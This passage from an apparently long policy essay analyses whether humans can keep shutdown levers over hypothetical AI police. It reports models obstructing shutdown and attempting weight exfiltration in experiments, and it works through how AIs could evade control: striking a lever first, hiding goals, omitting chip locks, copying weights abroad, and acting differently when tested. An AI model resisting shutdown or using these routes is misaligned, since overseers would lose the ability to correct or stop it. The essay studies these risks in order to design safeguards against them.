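In their model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, so both do best by continuing to trade.

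The total leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades, but that holds only up to a point. If each trade counts for a fraction d of the one before, an endless series of them is worth

3 ÷ (1 − d)

This exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With a trade every day, an AI could value next year's gains at about 80% of this year's and still prefer peace. With one trade a week, it would have to value them at nearly 97%. A more impatient AI would attack no matter how long the trading could have lasted.

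Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect human labour to stay useful for longer than most people think, because an AI that is better at everything may still prefer to do its most valuable work and pay people to maintain the servers. They accept that if human labour becomes worthless, trade protects people only until the AIs have bought what they want. Assadi's argument doesn't depend on human labour, so it better fits a world where AIs do nearly all the work.

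Their model also assumes that judges, police and soldiers will generally enforce the law. In the pension fund's country, AI systems do this work, so if an AI breaks a contract with the teachers, only other AIs would enforce the law against it.

Even with trade, mutual attack remains a stable outcome in the model, because a side that expects the other to strike does better by striking first. Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs rights would also help with this problem by showing them that humans meant to keep trading. They would still refuse AIs any right to copy or improve themselves, or to keep their affairs private, since each of these could make AIs suddenly stronger or harder to read.

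They raise the possibility of a lever only in a footnote, where they suggest that a "dead hand" that destroyed valuable resources after an AI takeover might prolong the peace. Another of their examples shows why. If a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so each prefers any settlement that gives it more than that.

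AI enforcers would have better odds. With a 90% chance of winning, they could expect 0.9 × 80% = 72% from a war, so humans could keep at most 28% in a peaceful settlement. If a dead hand raised the destruction after an AI victory to 50%, the AIs could expect only 0.9 × 50% = 45%, and humans might keep up to 55%. The dead hand would have to survive the AI attack, which is difficult for a device that depends on detectors and explosives. But the example shows that a lever could affect how much humans own, as well as whether there is a war.

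### A machine that wants to be corrected

The AIs in Salib and Goldstein's game have goals of their own, so they only lose by being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, instead models a machine that aims to satisfy its human's preferences but is uncertain what they are.

Suppose a police system of this kind is considering whether to seize the freight company's lorries. It estimates a 70% chance that the minister would count the seizure as a gain of 60 and a 30% chance that he or she would count it as a loss of 100. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. The system can also announce the plan and leave the switch within the minister's reach. If the minister knows what is best, and allows the seizure if it would be a gain but stops it if it would be a loss,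 this option is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42 on average. The system therefore has its own reason to leave the switch alone.

| Chance that the minister wants the seizure | Act at once | Leave it to the minister | Leave it to a minister who wrongly stops one good plan in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12 | 42 | 37.8 |
| 90% | 44 | 54 | 48.6 |
| 99% | 58.4 | 59.4 | 53.5 |
| 100% | 60 | 60 | 54 |

The benefit of leaving the decision to the minister shrinks as the system becomes more certain, from 30 at the top of the table to nothing at the bottom. If the minister sometimes makes mistakes, the benefit disappears sooner, and in this example a system more than about 94% sure does better by ignoring the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that human error weakens the machine's reason to defer.

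A lever would be safe to hold over a machine built this way, because the machine would treat the switch as useful information about its own goal. The lever would also be less necessary, because the machine would already be trying to pay the teachers if people wanted that. But nobody can yet confirm that an AI has this goal rather than another. AI police that had studied the minister for twenty years might also be very sure of their own judgement.

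### Suspension with a hearing

Two papers from late 2026 disagree on whether people can keep an off switch without making the systems it controls hostile. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (October 2026), Alexander and Simon argue that they can, even if the law comes to recognise some future AIs as persons. They take no position on whether anyone should build such AIs, and they don't think current ones qualify.

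Alexander and Simon distinguish a kill switch, which destroys a system, from an off-switch, which suspends it and stores its weights and current state. They expect AI persons to have a right to continue existing, comparable to the human right to life. A suspended system still exists and can resume where it left off, so suspension limits only its liberty. The law already limits people's liberty for public safety through quarantine, pre-trial detention and involuntary psychiatric commitment.

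In their proposal, a trusted AI without personhood would watch the others and suspend any that showed defined signs of danger. A board of humans and AIs would then hear the case and decide whether to restart the suspended AI, which would be represented by an agent it had chosen beforehand. An indefinite suspension without review would amount to deletion, so the board would review any continued suspension at set intervals. Each time, the government might have to show that no safe way to correct the fault had become available.

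Alexander and Simon think these guarantees would make AIs less likely to resist, because they would lose much less by being switched off. They cite the off-switch game in support, but the machine in that game has no stake in its own survival and defers because it is unsure what people want. Their point applies better to the AIs in Salib and Goldstein's game. A system that expects to wake up unharmed has less reason to strike first than one that expects deletion.

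But a milder penalty deters less. In the game over the teachers' dividend, the enforcers stood to gain 60 and to lose 200 if the lever stopped them. If they lost only 20 from a suspension and the lever worked half the time, they would expect to lose 10 and would keep the money. They would lose more from a suspension that lasted until the company paid. But the proposal is justified as a way to protect the public from serious harm, so a court applying it might well refuse to let the minister suspend a police force to collect a debt.

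The guarantees would also be hard to believe in some of the most important cases. Alexander and Simon would probably deny personhood to systems that people can't align with human values, so no right would protect those systems from deletion. They acknowledge that such systems would presumably resist. Their use of an AI to keep watch also raises Hurwicz's question again, since somebody has to be able to stop that AI too.

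Despite its name, the AI Kill Switch Act is closer to an off-switch in their sense, because the company would have to keep the model's weights. But it includes no right to be restarted, and without one an AI has little reason to care that its weights are in storage.

### The case against coercion

Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that threats are the wrong basis for dealing with advanced AI. She asks readers to imagine waking up as a highly intelligent being whose designers threaten to destroy it unless it adopts their values. She writes that she would react with mistrust.

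She says such a threat can work only if the AI values its own continuation and humans keep a permanent advantage over it in both information and physical power. For the first condition, she cites 2024 experiments by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues. In one set-up, the model Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out of the company's control 35–80% of the time when researchers gave it the opportunity.

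She thinks humans can't keep the advantage. An AI that expects people to retrain or delete it for showing its real goals will learn to hide them, and better monitoring teaches it to hide them better. Permanent control would also require anticipating every countermeasure of a faster and more intelligent opponent. She concludes that a regime of threats produces an AI that obeys in silence until it can free itself. Her alternative is a contract between humans and AIs that treats AIs as agents with their own rights, including the right not to be changed or interrupted without their consent.

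Alexander and Simon would let the government suspend a dangerous AI against its will as long as it got a hearing, whereas her rule against interference appears to allow no involuntary shutdown. Under that rule, the custodians in the teachers' case would have to give up the lever and rely on the police to honour the contract.

Sekatskaya's argument is strongest against threats that depend on knowing what an AI intends, and weaker against a lever that works without that knowledge. A chip that stops when its licence expires doesn't have to detect deception, and it stops the system even if the system objects. Her demand for a permanent advantage is also stricter than the custodians need, since a lever that worked for only thirty years would still protect the teachers during that time. But she identifies a real problem. If AI police hide their disagreements because the custodians might switch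 them off for having any, the custodians lose the warning they would need to use the lever in time.

### When a lever prevents an attack and when it invites one

Adding a lever to Salib and Goldstein's game shows what the disagreement depends on. Under their payoffs, the AIs get 5,000 from seizing everything. Suppose first that long-run trade with humans is worth 6,000 to them. If humans have no lever and no other way to attack, the AIs trade.

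Now give humans a lever that deletes the AIs permanently but that a surprise attack would destroy. The AIs have to consider the chance that humans will use it. If c is their confidence that humans will go on trading, they trade only if

6,000c > 5,000c + 1,000(1 − c)

so c has to be above 50%. The lever has made an attack possible where there was no reason for one.

The result depends on the lever's design. If the lever survives a surprise attack half the time and then stops the attackers, a one-sided attack is worth 2,500 on average, and the AIs keep trading if c is above 22%. If instead the lever only suspends the AIs and they value eventual restart at 800, being caught off guard is less bad for them, and the threshold is 17%. The last column repeats the calculation for AIs that get only 3,000 from trade, perhaps because human labour has lost most of its value.

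| Lever | Confidence needed if trade is worth 6,000 | Confidence needed if trade is worth 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None, the AIs always trade | The AIs always attack |
| Permanent, destroyed by a surprise attack | 50% | The AIs always attack |
| Permanent, survives half the time | 22% | 67% |
| Reversible, destroyed by a surprise attack | 17% | The AIs always attack |
| Reversible, survives half the time | 6% | 67% |

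The added numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. If AIs gain more from living with humans than from robbing them, as Assadi expects, people don't need a lever and holding one adds some risk. If AIs gain more from robbing humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, people without a lever lose everything, and only a lever that survives the first attack can help. A lever that an attack would destroy is a bad choice in either case, because it frightens the AIs without restraining them. The minister's substation crews are such a lever if AI police can arrest them in one morning. Locked chips are better because arresting the custodians doesn't produce a licence.

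Nobody can be sure which column applies, and the answer could change as human work loses value. That is a good reason to prefer a lever that is hard to destroy and reversible, because it carries the least risk if the AIs would have cooperated anyway and still offers some protection if they wouldn't.

Humans can also influence c. A shutdown would harm people, which makes the threat less credible but also reassures AIs that nobody will pull the lever on a whim. Custodians could reassure them further by publishing the only grounds on which they may refuse to sign, such as a court judgment that has gone unpaid for thirty days. AI police that pay their judgments then know they are safe, and every routine renewal is evidence that the custodians keep to the rule.

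Such a rule is hardest to trust when one side is gaining strength. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the Peloponnesian War, which Thucydides blamed on Sparta's alarm at the growth of Athens. If the custodians expect the AI police to be much more powerful in five years, they have a reason to stop them now, regardless of the published grounds. The police can work this out too, and their best time to attack the lever is before the custodians decide.

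## How levers weaken over time

People could lose a lever over AI enforcers even if nobody attacked it. The teachers need the lever to work when the freight company stops paying, which may be decades after engineers installed it.

*Can't we just unplug it?* grew out of a meeting at Britain's Foreign Office, where officials asked the author whether people could simply unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. The essay describes six properties that contribute to "un-unpluggability". Enough of any one of them can make a system very hard to switch off.

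| Property | What it means | How AI police might acquire it |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | An upgrade greatly extends what the police can do between two monthly renewals |
| Imperceptibility | People notice the gain, or the harm, too late | Spare computing power builds up under other departments' names |
| Robustness | No single failure stops the system | A second data centre takes over when the first loses power |
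| Dependence | A shutdown hurts people who rely on the system | The police software also dispatches ambulances |
| Defence | The system can act against people who try to stop it | Police guard the substation |
| Expansionism | The system copies itself, spreads or grows | The same model takes over border control and tax collection |

The essay leaves aside whether a system would have a motive to resist. Some might. In tests during 2025 and 2026, some AI models obstructed their own shutdown, in some cases after explicit instructions to allow it. But AI police that never resisted could still become very hard to stop, because people have ordinary reasons to give them several of these properties. Engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious design flaw, so the interior ministry's contractors would remove such points to keep the police running through storms and faults. Each point they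 removed would be a place where somebody could have stopped the system.

The essay's author expects dependence to cause trouble first and thinks emotional attachment to AI systems may matter as much as economic reliance on them.

### Why 81% coverage can be too little

Suppose every AI chip has a lock when AI systems first replace the police. Suppose also that total computing power then grows 2.5 times a year, nobody retires any chips, and 20% of new capacity has no lock. Growth of 2.5 times a year is realistic. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown at about that rate since 2024, and total capacity would grow at about the same rate if that continued. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, which is also about 2.5 times a year.

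If the original fleet counts as 1, the total after three years is 2.5³ = 15.6, of which 14.6 is new. The unlocked part is

0.2 × 14.6 = 2.9

so the lever still covers 12.7 out of 15.6, or 81%.

| Years | Total computing power | Unlocked | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 88% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 83% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 2.9 | 81% |
| 5 | 97.7 | 19.3 | 80% |

By the third year, the unlocked chips have 2.9 times the computing power of the whole original fleet, and that amount keeps growing about 2.5 times a year. Coverage never drops below 80%, and a minister who watched only the last column would think the problem had almost stopped by then.

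Coverage is useful to someone who wants to prevent large training runs, since a developer limited to unlocked chips would have only a fifth of the world's computing power. The police only need to run a finished model, which takes far less. If their system needs 5% of the original fleet, unlocked chips could run it after about three months, and could run 58 systems of that size after three years. The police would need access to those chips, which belong to other organisations, but AI systems operate those organisations' data centres too.

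Stricter rules would delay the point at which unlocked chips overtake the original fleet, from just under two years with 20% of new capacity unlocked to 4.3 years with 2% unlocked. The minister should therefore limit the total amount of unlocked computing power, based on what the police need to run, and treat the percentage as secondary.

With fast growth in chip capacity, a country that missed its first chance to install a lever could also catch up quickly, as long as chip makers cooperated. If no chips had locks at the start and 80% of new capacity did, locks would cover 75% of all capacity within three years.

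Getting all the chip designers to cooperate would be difficult. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of chips it designs itself, which a lock only in Nvidia's chips would miss. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. A complete lock would need the agreement of at least those five companies, one of which is Chinese.

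Ownership is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments could inspect five companies fairly easily, but the other 29% of computing power is enough to run many police systems. Nobody has a full list of the machines. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, but that range is an estimate, so the minister might not know the true coverage.

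### When AI designs and makes the chips

The unlocked 20% in the example could come from companies that never adopted the lock. AI systems that designed chips and ran the factories could also leave it out deliberately. Human engineers take years to develop a new chip, which limits how fast unlocked chips could spread today. AI designers might work much faster, and people might no longer know the layout well enough to notice a missing circuit. Google already uses AI to arrange components on some of its chips.

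A small number of bad chips would be enough. Suppose a factory makes a million chips and leaves the lock out of 10,000, or 1%. If inspectors test 100 chips at random, they have a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.99¹⁰⁰). Testing 300 cuts that chance to 5%. The test is easy, because inspectors only have to withhold a licence and see whether the chip still works. But they would have to pick the chips themselves, since a factory that knew the sample in advance could supply good ones. A designer could also make a chip that obeys its lock until it receives a secret signal. Taking some chips apart, as Petrie proposes, might reveal this if people still had the equipment and training.

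Governments could slow this decay by keeping people in charge of a stage that every advanced chip has to go through. One Dutch company, ASML, currently makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. An AI-run factory that needed new machines or spare parts would still depend on people as long as people ran ASML and AI systems couldn't build the machines themselves. Nobody knows how long it would take AI systems to become able to do that.

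### Power plants and copies abroad

Backup generators already keep data centres running for a while after the power is cut at the substation. A data centre with its own permanent power plant wouldn't need the substation. xAI, for example, ran its Memphis data centre partly on gas turbines at the site because the grid couldn't supply enough power in time. Turbines still need fuel, so a crew could close a valve on the gas pipeline. Solar panels and batteries need no fuel, so somebody would have to get past the guards to disconnect them.

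Companies switch to on-site power as fast as they can build it, which usually takes several years. Planning authorities could require on-site turbines to draw their gas through a valve that a human crew controls. Companies would resist a complete ban on generating power on site, since many do it to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

Copying a model is much quicker. If the police model's weights fill one terabyte, sending them over a connection of ten gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes:

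8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

The copying may be legal. An interior ministry might rent a data centre abroad so that policing could continue after an earthquake. Companies also lose track of copies they make for ordinary reasons. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* gives the example of GPT-4, then OpenAI's main model. To stop it everywhere, OpenAI would have had to switch off ChatGPT and several developer services, and Microsoft would have had to do the same with services of its own. Both companies probably also had experimental copies that nobody had listed.

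An AI system could also find somewhere to run where its operators couldn't shut it down. *Can we just pull the plug?*, another page from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that it might persuade a rogue state to host it, or run smaller, more efficient copies of itself on stolen computers. A copy abroad couldn't drive a patrol car whose own chip had stopped, but it could still direct any machines that were working.

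A register of every place where the police model runs would help track the legal copies. Engineers could slow secret copying by limiting the speed of the data centre's outgoing connection. At ten megabits a second, the same terabyte would take more than nine days to send, while the few kilobytes needed to request a chip's licence would still go out almost instantly. The limit would have to be set in equipment that the police couldn't reconfigure, and it would be unpopular with anyone who needed to send video.

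### Approvals that nobody understands

The first custodians might include a retired police chief who can read a duty log and tell whether something is wrong. Fifteen years later, AI systems may have redesigned the police several times, and the custodians may never have seen people do police work. They would be approving a summary that another AI system wrote.

Kolt warns that AI systems may change laws faster than people can learn them, or write judgments whose reasoning people can't understand. If that happens, a custodian who is allowed to refuse to sign only when the freight company hasn't paid a court judgment would need an AI system to tell them whether the company had paid.

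Custodians who use AI assistants may also push out those who don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, expects people to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous AI. If the teams are more efficient but express values that people wouldn't express when working alone, important work will gradually drift away from human values. For example, a custodian whose assistant had summarised 4,000 pages would seem better prepared than one who had read 40, and would probably get reappointed.

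Levers could weaken over one or two generations of custodians, and people might not notice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control in military systems may go undetected until people have given up authority. It suggests tracking human control over long periods to catch the trend early. Custodians could do this by recording, at each renewal, whether they could explain their decision without AI help.

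Custodians could also simplify their decision by judging the police on a few results that people can verify in person, such as paid judgments and released prisoners. They don't have to understand how the police system works to check whether $400 million has reached the teachers. This would keep the decision within human understanding for longer.

### The 240th renewal

Even custodians who understand the question can stop thinking about it. Suppose they renew the police's licence every month, and a good reason to refuse comes up once in twenty years. They would see 239 requests that deserve approval for every one that doesn't.

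People are bad at spotting things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The custodians would be reading reports about the police, which is a different task, but their bad cases would be even rarer, at one in 240.

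Repeated warnings can become routine too. *Can we just pull the plug?* complains that AI companies found a reason to dismiss each incident in which they saw their models planning to steal their own weights. For example, they said that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was too artificial.

Airports keep baggage screeners alert by using software to insert pictures of fake weapons into the scans. An auditor could similarly send the custodians false renewal requests, some with an unpaid judgment in the file. Signatures on the false requests would use a separate key, so a mistaken approval would have no effect. The custodians might mistake a genuine bad request for a test, but this would do no harm as long as they refused it.

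### Skills that leave with the crews

Opening a breaker by hand requires people who know which one to open. If a tenth of the trained crew leaves each year and nobody replaces them, half are gone in under seven years and 12% remain after twenty.

Recruitment may fall before AI takes over the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this anticipatory disinvestment: once people expect AI to do a job, companies stop training staff for it and young people stop learning it. An apprentice substation engineer, for example, would want to know whether anyone will still pay for the skill in 2050. The work then becomes harder to do without AI, which speeds up the shift to AI.

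Regular drills keep the remaining crew in practice but don't bring in new people. To recruit them, the city would have to guarantee careers in jobs that are rarely needed, as it does for some reserve soldiers. It would also have to keep the manual equipment, because even a trained crew can't hand-operate a substation's new breakers if they accept only commands from software.

### Grace periods, exemptions and repeal

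Political pressure mostly pushes towards longer grace periods, because a false stop harms people immediately, while a grace period that is too long harms nobody until the AI police revolt.

Suppose the link between the custodians and the chips fails as often as in the earlier example, and the city doubles the grace period after each false stop. With a 24-hour grace period, the first false stop comes after about two years on average, and the city extends the period to 48 hours. The next comes about 14 years later, and the city extends it to 96 hours. At that length the next false stop is more than 700 years away, so the pressure to lengthen the grace period mostly disappears. But the police now have four days to act after the custodians stop signing, instead of one.

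A second, independent link would remove the reason for each extension. If the city needs a longer period in an emergency, the law could make the extension expire after three months, so that someone would have to argue for it again.

Exemptions for essential services are harder to resist, because many are sensible. Exempting hospitals makes a shutdown less harmful and the threat of one more believable. But exempt chips can also run other things. If hospitals' exempt chips made up 2% of all computing power after three years in the earlier example, they would amount to 31% of the original fleet, enough to run six police systems. Ambulance dispatchers would ask for an exemption next, and then the police would ask for one because they clear the roads for ambulances.

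Hospitals could instead get 90-day licences, so that a short dispute with the police wouldn't affect them but nobody could use their chips to avoid the lever indefinitely. Simpler chips that run only approved medical software would be safer still, though hospitals would lose some flexibility.

Lawmakers may eventually repeal the whole arrangement. After twenty quiet years, the 500 standby workers in the earlier example would have cost $800 million, twice the unpaid dividend, and never have been needed. Supporters of repeal could argue that AI police have proved trustworthy. The quiet years would fit that explanation, but they would also fit the possibility that the lever kept the peace. Reversing a repeal would be difficult because it would require new chips from factories that AI systems run.

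A legislature could guard against this by delaying any repeal until after the next election. Its members would also have to read the bills they pass. Kolt notes that in 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written for one of its councillors. The others found out only afterwards. Kolt warns that an AI system that drafts the laws governing it could write lenient ones. A new definition of "licence" on page 900 of a bill might have the same effect as a repeal.

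### Losing influence without an attack

Kulveit and colleagues give a broader reason why governments might let this happen. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. That need has always been there, so people rarely notice how much it protects them.

A government that relies on police and soldiers can't treat the people it recruits them from too badly. Relying on citizens' taxes restrains a government too. States that live on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states that live on taxes from AI companies. A government that needs neither its citizens' work nor their taxes has little reason to maintain a lever for their benefit.

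Competition and lobbying can weaken human levers without any AI system planning it. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officers may fall behind its rivals. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money lobbying for more of it. People might stay rich as they lose control, with low crime and good public services, and see no reason to object. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

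*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar sequence. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they hand more decisions to AI. People lose the ability to make those decisions, and then the ability to challenge them. The paper argues for this sequence without measuring it, but a monthly meeting of seven custodians is the kind of procedure that an efficiency review would cut.

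Kulveit and colleagues also warn that using one institution to make up for the failure of another can overload the one that still works. A lever can be overloaded in this way if workers can no longer strike and soldiers can no longer refuse orders. Every human claim then depends on the lever's few custodians, and anyone who wants to end those claims has only those people to influence.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. A working lever is one such means, because people who had let AI run almost everything could still use it to bargain for some control. The lever's decay may therefore matter more than the earlier loss of influence.

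Critics doubt that the process would go so far. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that people would still own the capital after they stopped earning wages, and that governments could tax any income from AI systems at more than 50%. Its author thinks the story is convincing only if AI systems' goals conflict with people's or a few people end up with all the power. If AI did what people wanted, the leaders of the largest countries and companies could ask it whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to agree on a response. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

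The point about capital doesn't help the teachers, who own a third of the freight company and still can't collect a dividend. They would also lose if power ended up with a few people instead of with AI. The notes' stronger point is that because the change would be gradual, people could study it and respond to problems as they appeared, with help from AI. But their means of responding may have decayed in the meantime.

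In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios show people sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. The feedback in them only makes things worse, whereas in history people have organised, fought over new technologies and sometimes changed how those technologies developed. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very powerful AI could itself cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

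People seem to react quickly to a dramatic incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, which followed OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face within days, is partial evidence of this. Protests over extending a grace period from 24 hours to 48 are harder to imagine.

### Testing the lever

A lever that nobody uses can break without anyone knowing. Suppose the breaker at each of the police's three data centres develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, and that crews test all three on the same day and repair any fault immediately. This table gives the chance that the breakers would work on a random day between tests.

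| Time between tests | One breaker works | All three work |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| One year | 95% | 86% |
| Ten years | 63% | 32% |

If nobody tested the breakers for twenty years, the chance that all three still worked would be about 0.2%. The same reasoning applies to radios, keys, and people's memory of where the fuel valve is.

The AI police would also learn from tests who the crews are, how long each one takes to arrive, and which site the crews reach last. If a test cut off an emergency line, a conscientious contractor would recommend a second power supply so that it couldn't happen again. Unless somebody reviewed repairs for their effect on the lever, each test could lead to improvements that made the next shutdown less effective.

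A lever that passes a test could still fail in a revolt. Kolt notes that AI systems often recognise when people are evaluating them and behave differently. AI police might comply with an annual shutdown test because they will be running again by the afternoon, but resist a permanent shutdown. Unannounced tests would be more informative, but a city would need to keep its fallback staff ready at all times.

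To reduce what the police learn, the custodians could test one site at a time on random dates and change the crews and routes afterwards. They would still need to test all three sites together occasionally, because a single-site test can't show whether the crews can act at the same moment.

Chip locks are much easier to test. The custodians could let the licence expire on a few randomly chosen chips every week, and the police would learn only that those chips stop, which the custodians want them to know. The private key would stay secret however often the custodians did this. At the substation, the police could use what they learned from one test to stop the crews the next time.
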